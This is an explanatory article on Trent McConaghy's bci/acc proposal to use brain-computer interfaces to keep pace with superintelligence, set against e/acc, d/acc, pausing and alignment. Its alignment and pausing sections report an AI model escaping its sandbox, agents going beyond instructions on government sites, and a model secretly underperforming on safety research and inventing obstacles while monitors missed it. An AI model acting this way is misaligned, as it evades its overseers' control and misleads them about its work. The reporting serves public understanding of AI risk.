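# bci/acc: Trent McConaghy's case for using brain-computer interfaces to compete with superintelligent AI

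## Who proposed bci/acc, what it claims and who took it up

bci/acc is a proposal to speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces, and to get them to millions of people, so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI. Trent McConaghy, an AI engineer and the founder of the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol, set it out around the start of 2024 in an essay, "bci/acc: A Pragmatic Path to Compete with Artificial Superintelligence". He has argued for it since in podcasts, slide decks and conference talks.

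The "bci" in bci/acc stands for brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain to control a computer and, in some designs, also sends signals back to the brain. The "acc" comes from e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants many parties to develop technology, above all AI, and to do it faster. McConaghy considers his proposal a branch of e/acc, as he told Jim Rutt in early 2024 on The Jim Rutt Show podcast episode *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*.

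Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the range of intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds them in nearly all of those tasks. McConaghy's definition of ASI varies slightly. He described it to Rutt first as far better than people in many domains, then as far better in all of them, and AI could meet the first definition before the second. His slide deck *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* uses the stricter definition, an AI that "can do all tasks at a level far exceeding a human".

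### From chip design to brain interfaces

McConaghy grew up on a pig farm in rural Canada, taught himself to program in the 1980s and found a used book on AI at a garage sale when he was about ten, according to Jeff Wilser's *Is Crypto-AI Really a Match Made in Heaven?*, an article for the cryptocurrency outlet CoinDesk. He began AI research at the Canadian Department of Defense in 1997, according to his speaker's biography, CoinDesk's *Trent McConaghy*. Two companies followed, both applying AI to chip design. ADA, which he dates to 1998 in a profile for the conference organiser KuppingerCole, generated analog circuits automatically, and the chip-software firm Synopsys bought it in 2004. Solido dealt with variation that arises in chips during manufacture, and Siemens bought it in 2017. From 2013 he worked on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party controls, and in 2017 he started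 Ocean Protocol, where people can sell or share data for training AI without handing it to a middleman.

None of these companies made brain interfaces. McConaghy first came to the technology as a customer. In the mid-1990s he tried a device from The Other 90%, a company founded by a former president of Atari. It took electrical readings from the skin of one finger, and the player steered a skier down a video-game slope by thinking about it. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he hit about 70% of the poles, that some other people hit all of them, and that without a finger in the sensor the skier missed most. The device was a skin sensor, not a brain interface, and his memory of a game from nearly thirty years earlier is weak evidence that it worked, but the experience convinced him that the idea had promise. He kept buying similar devices as they came out, but the signal always disappointed him,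 and he never thought it good enough to build a company on.

About ten years before the Rutt interview, McConaghy began to see BCIs as an answer to the danger from superintelligence. He was wary of saying so in public because it sounded wild, and he dates his first published statement to 2016. Wilser points to an essay from that year, "The AI Existential Threat: Reflections of a Recovering Bio-Narcissist", in which he described people eventually leaving their biological bodies behind.

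McConaghy had not settled on how they would get there when Wilser interviewed him for the CoinDesk article in September 2023. He thought a computer might hold a scan of the brain, a machine might replicate the whole body atom by atom, or earbuds and smart glasses might gradually take on brain-reading functions. By the time he spoke to Rutt a few months later, he had narrowed the options. He said uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, was still mostly a scientific problem and would come too late to matter, while BCIs had become an engineering problem.

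The name bci/acc seems to date from the winter of 2023–24. McConaghy's slide deck *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies* contains most of the argument but not the name. A second deck, *bci/acc*, has much the same slides and uses the name. Both list Apple's Vision Pro headset as due in "early 2024", so he probably wrote them before it went on sale that February. The Foresight Institute (2023), a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, gives 29 November 2023 as the date of its recording of a talk with a title very similar to the solarpunk deck's. Elon Musk announced the first human implant by Neuralink, his BCI company, at the end of January 2024, and Rutt called McConaghy's essay new in a conversation within days of that implant. That puts the essay's publication in the same winter, though the exact day is uncertain.

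Around then McConaghy also presented the idea to a NASA group that studies existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Wilser describes the talk as recent in the notes to a March 2024 podcast episode, *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*.

### The argument

Put together from the Rutt interview and the three decks, the case runs as follows.

1. ASI is near. Companies and governments stand to gain so much money and power from stronger AI that they will keep pouring computing power into it.
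2. ASI may disregard human interests, much as humans disregard those of ants.
3. Nobody can reliably stop ASI from arriving, or confine it once it has.
4. To keep a role in the future, humans must therefore be able to compete with it, and only minds running on comparable hardware can. McConaghy calls such hardware a "competitive substrate".
5. Two routes lead there, uploading and BCIs, and only BCIs could be ready in time.
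6. So people should speed up BCIs, and spread them widely enough that a good part of humanity can compete.

McConaghy reaches the fourth step by elimination. In the decks he goes through the rival responses to AI risk, such as slowing down or building a better cage, and gives most of them a one-line objection. This argument is only as strong as its list of alternatives and the objections to each. In two of the decks he writes that a competitive substrate "has promise", and he told Rutt he hoped for a fighting chance. By 2025 the blurb for a CoinDesk conference session, *Humanity's Only Hope*, had him calling BCIs the "only hope we have". That is a stronger claim, because it requires every other approach to fail, whereas the earlier one requires only that BCIs improve the odds.

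McConaghy also has a motive beyond survival. He opens the decks by asking what people ultimately want, and answers that they want to explore and reshape the cosmos. In two of them he notes that a journey to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the sun, takes 4.3 years at the speed of light and 73,000 years at the speed of the Voyager probe. Biological bodies do not last that long, but minds that can leave biology behind might make the trip, so McConaghy would have a reason to want the merger even if ASI turned out to be harmless.

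The second step rests mostly on an analogy with ants. McConaghy told Rutt that humans are more than a thousand times as smart as ants, that people would refuse if ants asked them to make themselves as dim as ants, and that ASI will be to humans as humans are to ants. When he made the argument to Wilser, he put the factor at a hundred. Neither number comes from a measurement, and the argument hardly depends on which is right.

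The blog Wait But Why had already compared people to ants in 2015, to explain that a superintelligent machine could spend years trying to teach us a little of what it knows and still fail. McConaghy uses the comparison to argue that a being that far above us has no need to care what we want.

His conclusion from the ant analogy is more modest than some retellings suggest. Genetic Literacy Project's *Convergence of AI and the blockchain* (2023), a summary of his views, says he argues that superintelligent AI "will inevitably view human preferences as irrelevant". He told Rutt only that there is no guarantee ASI will respect human rights. The chance might be 10% or 90%, and he did not claim to know. The analogy shows that disregard is possible but not that it is likely, since people are building the AI and have some say in its aims, whereas ants had no hand in making people. The likelihood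 matters because his case ends in brain implants for healthy people, and a 90% chance of indifference would justify much more surgical risk than a 10% chance.

### How near is superintelligence?

McConaghy told Rutt in early 2024 that ASI was perhaps three to ten years away, or between 2027 and 2034. He based this on conversations with others in the field, his reading and the rush to buy chips. He measures hardware with a unit borrowed from the programmer George Hotz, in which 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations a second, equals "1 person" of computing power. He said that chips had reached that level about ten years earlier and that the largest systems now had the power of a hundred people or more.

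Later in 2024, he split the estimate into two parts in The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*. He expected AGI in three to six years, between 2027 and 2030, and ASI one to three years after that, between 2028 and 2033. The episode was about the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a merger of Ocean's crypto token with those of two other projects. Nobody in the conversation connected the alliance to bci/acc.

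McConaghy explained the gap with arithmetic. AI capacity had grown about tenfold a year for the past five to seven years, with hardware, data and better algorithms all contributing. In technology, a tenfold gain often makes a qualitative difference. One year after AGI, machines would have ten times its capacity, which might already count as superintelligence, and after three years they would have a thousand times, which certainly would. The weakest step in this argument is treating capacity and intelligence as nearly interchangeable. A thousand times the computing power need not make a mind a thousand times as capable, and McConaghy offers no way of converting one into the other.

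Goertzel, an AGI researcher who heads the alliance, gave almost the same dates for a different reason. He said an AGI as good as a human could do AI research and so improve its own software. Rutt also thought the second step would be quick, because human working memory is so small that a machine could easily surpass it. He had doubts about the first step, pointing out that a teenager of below-average intelligence learns to drive in a week, while the makers of self-driving cars had spent tens of billions of dollars and still needed people standing by to take over. In the earlier interview he had said he suspected ASI was more than ten years off.

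McConaghy's window has not yet opened, so for now his forecast can only be compared with other people's. Goertzel cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2045. The 2029 date falls within McConaghy's range for AGI, but 2045 is eleven years after his window for ASI closes. Goertzel thought 2045 was much too late, since an AGI that can improve its own software should not need sixteen years. People who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore still differ by more than a decade about ASI, because they disagree about the step from one to the other, which McConaghy's arithmetic supports least well.

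In the conversation with Goertzel, McConaghy himself raised the further complication that ASI might not come through AGI. He imagined a system that predicts the weather for every square kilometre of the planet, vastly more powerful than any AI of the day and quite harmless. If the first superintelligence were of that kind, step one would be true, but step two would be largely irrelevant to it.

The sooner ASI arrives, the more urgent bci/acc's case for competing with it, but the less time there is to develop, approve and sell the interfaces. If ASI is far off, BCIs have time to mature, but so do uploading and the other responses that McConaghy rules out or sets aside. His argument works best if ASI arrives late enough for BCIs to be ready but too early for the other responses. He acknowledged the risk of having too little time when he told Rutt that BCI development was losing the race.

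### Who took it up

Most of the attention came from podcasters, and much of it from people close to cryptocurrency. Rutt questioned the idea most closely. He agreed with McConaghy that no slowdown would happen, and found the long-term story compelling. But he called some proposed consumer uses hand-wavy, doubted that anything short of implants would be enough against ASI, and suggested that a direct line into the brain might be exactly what a hostile ASI would want. In the later episode Rutt disclosed that he had long held Ocean's tokens, though this does not seem to have made his questions less critical.

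Wilser viewed it more favourably. His CoinDesk article is mostly sceptical of claims that blockchains can make AI safe. In it, he wrote that McConaghy's vision was still science fiction, but he found the step-by-step route through earbuds and glasses "surprisingly plausible". In the notes to the 2024 podcast, it "almost feels…plausible". Lukas Petersson, in *Trent McConaghy*, a two-hour episode of the podcast Audio Tokens, presented bci/acc as an alternative to the usual discussions of AI safety, which ask how humans can survive once they are no longer the most capable beings on Earth. Petersson thought that would be very hard, and McConaghy's answer was "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em."

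The Foresight Institute hosted talks by McConaghy in 2023 and 2024 and featured him on a podcast in January 2024. In his Foresight Institute profile, *Trent McConaghy*, he says his long-term goal is to secure a role for humanity in an increasingly autonomous world, and that "bci/acc is the path".

A search for the essay by title and another for criticism of it found no published reply that names it, whether from e/acc, from supporters of d/acc (a variant by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that favours defensive and decentralized technology) or from people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A reply may exist somewhere less visible, but nobody prominent in those camps appears to have published a detailed critique, so the objections have to come from Rutt's questions and from writing about similar ideas.

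In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous alignment writer niplav examined Musk's claim that Neuralink exists to help with alignment. Sceptics had answered Musk by citing a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but niplav pointed out that the chapter discusses whether BCIs could produce superintelligence, not whether the result would be safe. After reviewing arguments on both sides, niplav concluded that nobody had explained in enough detail how BCIs would make AI go well. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a similar proposal, argued that an AI you do not trust is the last thing to connect to a brain, and that one trying to help you will understand ordinary speech. The commenter also thought that the limit was the speed of human thought, not the bandwidth of the connection. These objections also apply to McConaghy's proposal, which relies on more bandwidth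 to keep the human in charge.

### Earlier and later proposals to merge with AI

The idea that humans should merge with AI was common in Silicon Valley well before the essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) quotes this line as evidence that the view is widespread. Musk had also made merging with AI the purpose of Neuralink. *Be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting electrodes into a human brain and connecting them to an artificial neural network, which would learn to predict the brain's activity and write to it. Its writers, who say they are not neuroscientists, present this as a possible route to gradual uploading.

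The idea still had appeal in 2026, when the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference that humans and AI were about to merge. In *Why humans should merge with AI*, he draws on evolutionary biology and urges people to "eat the AI". He expects the pressure to come from colleagues, with one getting a brain chip first and others holding out, as they did with smartphones, until the advantages are too great to refuse. McConaghy's decks similarly predict that healthy consumers will start to want implants once they see what patients with medical ones can do. TED's description of the talk does not mention McConaghy, and the reasoning is natural enough that the two could have reached it separately.

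McConaghy mainly added to Altman's remark and Musk's company a plan for bringing implants to the public. Neuralink starts with surgery on patients. McConaghy wants entrepreneurs to also start with headsets and glasses that people buy because they are useful, and let demand for better performance lead the public to implants. He also raised a concern from his own trade about who controls the data from a device that can read thoughts. He wants each user to control it with a cryptographic key, as bitcoin owners control their coins. His slogan, "Not your keys, not your thoughts", is adapted from one used in the bitcoin world.

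## How bci/acc differs from accelerationism, pausing and alignment

In his deck *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy considers seven other responses to ASI before he proposes a competitive substrate. People could accept being replaced by AI as part of evolution, confine the AI, slow its development, let everyone build it, have an AGI solve the problem, align a finished model from outside, or align a model while it grows. He objects to the first six and uses the seventh in his own scheme. He gave longer versions of several objections on The Jim Rutt Show, whose *Transcript of EP 222* is the best record of his reasoning.

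### Accepting AI or caging it

McConaghy associates Google co-founder Larry Page with the evolutionary view that AI is the next phase of humanity and people should let it take over. McConaghy, who worked on evolutionary algorithms for a long time, thinks things may well turn out that way. He objects only that he is human, wants to stick around, and would like humanity to have a part in what comes next. Someone on Page's side could correctly answer that a species' wish to survive does not show that its successors would be worse, but few people need an argument for wanting to survive.

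McConaghy expects that in a century intelligence will exist as patterns on whatever hardware has replaced silicon, and he hopes only that some of those patterns will have a human history. He and Page could agree that minds will largely leave biology behind, but they differ over whose descendants those minds should be.

Confinement means running an AI where it cannot affect the outside world, with people ready to switch it off. McConaghy argues that a superintelligent AI would spread itself across many machines, like Bitcoin, which runs on tens of thousands of computers that nobody can turn off all at once. He also thinks better security would not help, because people are the weak point. His example is the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who got passwords by phoning offices with invented emergencies. Rutt added that his own successes as a young hacker had all come from deceiving people.

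The Bitcoin comparison applies only if an AI has already escaped, which confinement is meant to prevent. Bitcoin also survives because thousands of people choose to keep it running on ordinary computers. The largest AI models need specialised chips, which McConaghy described as permanently sold out, so an escaped model would have fewer computers it could run on.

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in Time that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. Confinement failed, but the company could still stop training. Confinement can be useful if it holds weaker systems long enough for people to study and correct them, even if it can't hold a superintelligence forever. McConaghy's objection does not address that use.

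### Slowing down

McConaghy's slide on slowing AI development says there are "no actual brakes". A slowdown works only if everyone joins, he told The Jim Rutt Show, because a single party that kept going could dominate the rest. He sees the main contest as one between the United States and China, each with its proxies, and thinks there is too much at stake for either to give way. Nuclear disarmament is his precedent: after decades of talks, the weapons are still there. (They are also far fewer than at their Cold War peak, so the precedent is better evidence against abolition than against limits.)

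Rutt's example was the open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it at first, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Rutt said that absolutely nothing happened.

McConaghy also said governments use safety as a pretext for more control and surveillance, so during a slowdown, development would continue inside groups that the state runs or tracks. He thinks a slowdown would also leave the main problem unsolved, since people would still have to find a way to live with ASI.

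McConaghy is right that delay solves nothing by itself, but this is a weak argument for him to make. Any solution that takes time needs delay, and he admits that BCIs are losing the race. A few more years before ASI would help bci/acc as much as any other approach. Rutt made a similar reply, imagining Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asking for ten more years to get the mathematics to work.

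The fear of state control is more serious, and Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, shares it. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) describes nine small Twitter polls in which people chose between a single body monopolising advanced AI with a decade's head start and AI being delayed by a decade for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Twitter polls are poor evidence of public opinion, but Buterin took them to suggest that an outright ban on the most advanced research, which gives nobody a monopoly, might be more popular than licences that leave the work to a few. McConaghy does not consider that kind of slowdown.

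The argument about defectors depends on what they expect to gain by building ASI first. If ASI will serve whoever builds it, holding back while a rival continues is foolish. But McConaghy's case starts from the possibility that ASI will disregard everyone, including its builders, in which case the defector loses too. Governments that believed this would have good reason to agree on a halt and verify that others complied. A government that races must either doubt the danger or expect to control the ASI, and evidence could change either belief.

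OpenAI has since shown that a lab can stop. It halted frontier training and moved resources into safety in the pause that Heath reported on 18 August 2026. It stopped again in September, according to Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. The second pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

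So "no actual brakes" is wrong about individual labs. But McConaghy's argument to Rutt was about a halt that binds everyone, whereas OpenAI decided when to pause and when to restart, and no rival had to follow. Condon notes that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. President Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping that week to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he then said the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. If the lead is that large, though, the US could pause for a while without being overtaken.

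On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something in between. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past a limit. The proposed measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

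Even if the labs found a better measure, their agreement would restrain only those that joined. An international halt would also need governments that could inspect one another's data centres and were willing to punish cheating. No such halt existed in early December 2026, so McConaghy's prediction about it had so far been more accurate than his slogan.

### Letting everyone build it

If nobody can slow AI down, the next question is who gets to build it, and supporters of e/acc think everyone should. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in his newsletter, starts from the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy. It describes life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of that tendency. E/acc aims to speed up this process so that larger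 and smarter civilizations spread beyond the Earth.

The notes favour markets and competition over control from above. They argue that planners work from models that are much too simple for a complex society, and that regulation suppresses the variety that lets a society adapt. This is a reasonable argument against clumsy regulation. The argument from physics is weaker, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. To illustrate this, one commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe.

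Verdon and another founder of the movement, the pseudonymous Bayeslord, have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI, according to The New Atlantis. They object to letting fear guide innovation.

McConaghy considers bci/acc a branch of e/acc, and told The Jim Rutt Show that he was partial to e/acc. He praised its idea of thousands, or even billions, of superintelligent AIs keeping one another in check, which he compared to the three branches of the US government and the many nodes of a blockchain. But in his slides he lists "Let everyone have at it, speed it up" among the responses that fail, because it "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking".

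The two statements are compatible if a balance of power among AIs would stop any one AI from ruling but leave humans out. Ants, likewise, gain little from a balance of power among humans. bci/acc would then repair e/acc by making humans part of the balance. McConaghy does not spell this out, but it fits his remark that e/acc is open to BCIs and has just not emphasised them.

Even so, he and the founders want different things. According to the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and treating transhumanism, the enhancement of humans, as the only moral path is "awfully anthropocentric". Someone who accepts this could consider it a success if AI overtook humanity. That is very close to the evolutionary view that McConaghy rejects at the top of his list.

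McConaghy's enthusiasm for decentralization is also hard to reconcile with his argument about confining AI. He welcomed projects that would train AI across blockchains and let all participants own the result. His *bci/acc* deck describes existing decentralized AI agents as "sovereign" and says ASI will be sovereign too. But he argued that confinement fails because nobody can switch such systems off. Wide distribution may well prevent a monopoly, but it also makes a dangerous model harder to recall.

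Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* that e/acc presents innovation as a fixed path that people must accept rather than direct. He also calls the movement fascist, which is hard to reconcile with the notes' hostility to central control. His charge of determinism is fairer, and it applies to part of bci/acc. McConaghy explained the rush for computing power to Rutt in terms of what technology wants, an idea he took from the writer Kevin Kelly. He cited Meta's purchase of 350,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, but people at Meta made that purchase and could have decided otherwise.

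### Buterin's d/acc

McConaghy's proposal is closer to d/acc than to e/acc, though he mentioned d/acc to Rutt only in passing, as an offshoot of e/acc that focuses on other things.

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" means that Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without a powerful central authority, and to discourage those that favour attackers. His model is Switzerland, where mountains helped keep invaders out and so made it easier to leave power with the cantons. Vaccines, air filtering, secure phones and tools for checking claims online could offer similar protection elsewhere.

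*My techno-optimism* concedes that none of this deals with superintelligent AI. Buterin doubts that many AIs would stay in balance. At Ethereum, it took deliberate effort to cut the share of the network running one dominant program from above 70% to under 45%, and a self-improving AI could pull ahead much faster than a program gains users. He adds that even if the balance held, humans would be pets. McConaghy makes the same objection to speeding up, but less bluntly.

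Buterin therefore turns to merging, for reasons much like McConaghy's. He argues that unless a world government can find every small group with a few graphics chips, someone will eventually build a superintelligence, and people using tools with their hands will not be able to compete with it. He would start with software in which a person and an AI work on something together. BCIs would come next, cutting each exchange between human and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain and, eventually, uploading might follow, and an uploaded mind could keep backups of itself. He published this in late 2023, at about the time McConaghy was developing bci/acc.

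McConaghy's plan relies entirely on BCIs, whereas Buterin puts them late in a broader programme that he thinks is worthwhile even if fears about AI prove unfounded. Buterin also worries that the changes BCIs bring are irreversible and could give powerful people a further advantage. He would like a security-minded open-source movement to take the lead rather than closed companies and venture capital funds. McConaghy hopes that as many as a hundred companies will compete for the market, though he too wants users to control their own brain data.

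Buterin and McConaghy disagree most about pausing AI. In 2023 Buterin presented merging as something developers could be offered to build, alongside the demand to pause AI. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, kept d/acc's core and went further on pausing. He suggested that if making companies and users legally liable for harm proved too weak, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment. McConaghy's argument about defectors implies that nobody could ever build such a mechanism.

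Buterin still wants to keep humans closely involved. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's autonomous AI agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). But brain interfaces do not seem to be central to the argument between the two movements. The topics listed for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate between Buterin and Verdon that spring, included open hardware, autonomous agents and slowing AI down, but not BCIs.

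### Alignment

McConaghy objects that aligning a finished model with what he calls a "post-hoc wrapper" leads to "endless jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, and he is right that people can often get around filters added afterwards. However, a jailbreak shows that a person can misuse a model, which is a different problem from a model that pursues bad aims unprompted. Developers also do much of their alignment work during training, and the objection does not apply to that work.

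McConaghy answers the idea of having an AGI solve the problem with a clown emoji, presumably because people would need an AGI they could trust before they could trust its solution. Alignment researchers can reply that they don't need to trust an AGI's work where they can check it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People already knew how to measure these failures, so they could tell whether a fix had worked.

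OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) makes McConaghy's clown argument more plausible, because an AI that quietly does worse at safety research is a poor candidate for solving alignment unsupervised. Staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as capabilities research. The model's responses did not mention that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

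The remaining option is to align an AI as it grows. McConaghy asks on his slide whether we can align something a thousand times smarter than us, and answers "Start with 1x," meaning that people should first align a system of roughly human ability, then keep it aligned as it gets stronger. He applies the same method to the co-brain, which would begin weak and gain power only as its owner's brain learned to keep it aligned. bci/acc therefore still has an alignment problem, but it moves the problem from the lab to millions of individuals, who must each align their own machine.

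OpenAI's result is also a reason for caution about this method. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of work, but that good behaviour did not carry over to a stronger model. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. McConaghy would raise a co-brain's power in smaller steps than between two commercial models, which might help, but he has no evidence that it would.

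If gradual alignment works, labs could use it on AI that isn't connected to anyone's brain, and much of the need to compete with ASI would disappear. If it fails, a co-brain is dangerous to its owner. bci/acc makes the most sense between those two cases, where a brain can supervise a machine better than a lab can. McConaghy's reason for thinking a brain might do so is bandwidth. Buterin offers another reason, that a person who gives feedback at every step has less cause to hand the high-level planning to the AI.

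## How a silicon co-brain is supposed to work, and whether it could

McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show that silicon has ten million times the raw processing power of a human brain. He proposes a silicon co-brain, a computer linked to one person's brain that works as part of that person's mind. Together, the brain and computer are meant to be able to compete with superintelligent AI. The link would let the person use the computer's power and let the brain keep the computer's aims in line with the person's own.

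The co-brain would start out weak, because McConaghy thinks a powerful one would feel like a separate being from the first day. It might have a tenth of the brain's power, and the brain would correct it continuously. As bandwidth rose, the co-brain's power would grow to half the brain's, then equal it, and eventually reach a thousand times as much. In the last stage, when the owner is 90 and dying, McConaghy would have them drop the biological brain, like clipping a fingernail, and carry on in silicon.

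He compares the correction to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those people's preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In McConaghy's version, one person gives all the feedback in real time, straight from the brain.

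He expects owners to feel that the co-brain is part of them, as cyclists do with a bicycle and typists with a keyboard, because we are "natural-born cyborgs". (He credited the phrase to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, but it is the title of a 2003 book by the philosopher Andy Clark.) They may well feel that way, but a bicycle has no aims of its own, so the experience of riding one is a poor guide to whether a co-brain would stay loyal.

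### How much feedback would the owner give?

The schedule works only if feedback keeps up with power. A rough calculation of what that would take starts with McConaghy's figure of 20 petaflops for one brain. It also assumes that feedback flows at 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neurobiologists Zheng and Meister (2024) give that as the overall rate of human behaviour.

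| Co-brain's power | Operations per second | Feedback (bits per second) | Operations per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 brains | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 brains | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 brains | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 brains | 2 × 10²² | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

If bandwidth stays the same while the co-brain grows from a tenth of a brain to a thousand brains, each bit of feedback has to guide 10,000 times as much computation. Keeping the original ratio would require 100,000 bits a second.

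McConaghy's decks differ on whether bandwidth would keep up with computing power. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces* promises at least 100 times more storage, computing power and bandwidth. The solarpunk deck promises 1,000 times the bandwidth but a million times the computing power. The last row of the table shows the solarpunk figures, starting from 10 bits a second. The owner there has no more say over each operation than with a thousand-brain machine and no extra bandwidth.

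Nobody knows how many operations per bit would be too many. RLHF works with little feedback because the reward model generalises from a limited number of comparisons to vastly more answers. But the model can generalise wrongly, and the more a co-brain does between corrections, the more its owner has to take on trust.

Both inputs are uncertain, though the ten-thousandfold increase doesn't depend on either. McConaghy didn't tell Rutt how he got the 20 petaflops. Rutt's figures, 100 trillion synapses each firing about once a second, come to 10¹⁴ events a second. Reaching 20 petaflops would take 200 calculations per event, and nobody knows what the right number is.

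The figure of 10 bits a second rests on more evidence, but it is approximate. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so how hard a typist hits a key doesn't count. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second. Across a dozen activities, they list rates from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39.

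### Is bandwidth the real limit?

McConaghy says that he thinks much faster than he can talk, and that language therefore slows down both brain and machine. Zheng and Meister call this belief the "Musk illusion". People could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel able to have them all at once, but the thoughts come one at a time.

Zheng and Meister's best evidence comes from a sport in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds and took in 65 bits, or roughly 12 bits a second. Inspection needs very little movement, so if slow fingers were the problem, it should have been much faster than typing, but it was only slightly faster. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and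 that he might as well use a telephone.

If they are right, McConaghy needs faster thought, which a faster connection to the brain won't provide. But they can't explain the limit. Even chess grandmasters consider one move at a time, although a realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000 neurons, and the brain has room for a great many such circuits. Since nobody understands the limit, a device might be able to get around it.

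Behaviour may also understate how much an implant could read. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, reports reading more than 200 bits a second from a sheep, about five times the rate of human speech. It played tones to the animal and decoded the brain's response. So an implant can pick up more than behaviour conveys, but those bits described what the sheep heard rather than anything it chose to communicate.

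*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) centers on this distinction. An interface may record an enormous amount of neural activity, but software can decode a smaller number of meaningful states from it, and the person would confirm only some of those as what they intend. For example, a word can become active in the brain's language system before another is selected instead, and a person can prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring large gains at first, then diminishing returns as the time people take to form and confirm their intentions becomes the limit. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain holds a much faster inner stream of plans and meanings.

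Jiang is writing mainly about communication, but a co-brain might not need its owner to confirm everything. It could learn from moments of surprise, unease or approval that the owner never puts into words, which could raise the feedback well above 10 bits a second. This is probably the best defence of McConaghy's plan against Zheng and Meister. But people do not endorse all their reactions, so a co-brain trained on them might act on cravings and prejudices that its owner would reject.

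In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom raises a related doubt, that sending more data into the brain would do little for thought unless the brain's capacity to process it were upgraded too. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a great deal of the brain is dedicated to interpreting them. Since most of the brain is involved in making sense of data, upgrading that capacity would amount to building a human-level AI, which could run just as well outside the skull. Bostrom adds that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen and keyboard, without the risk of infection, bleeding or cognitive decline.

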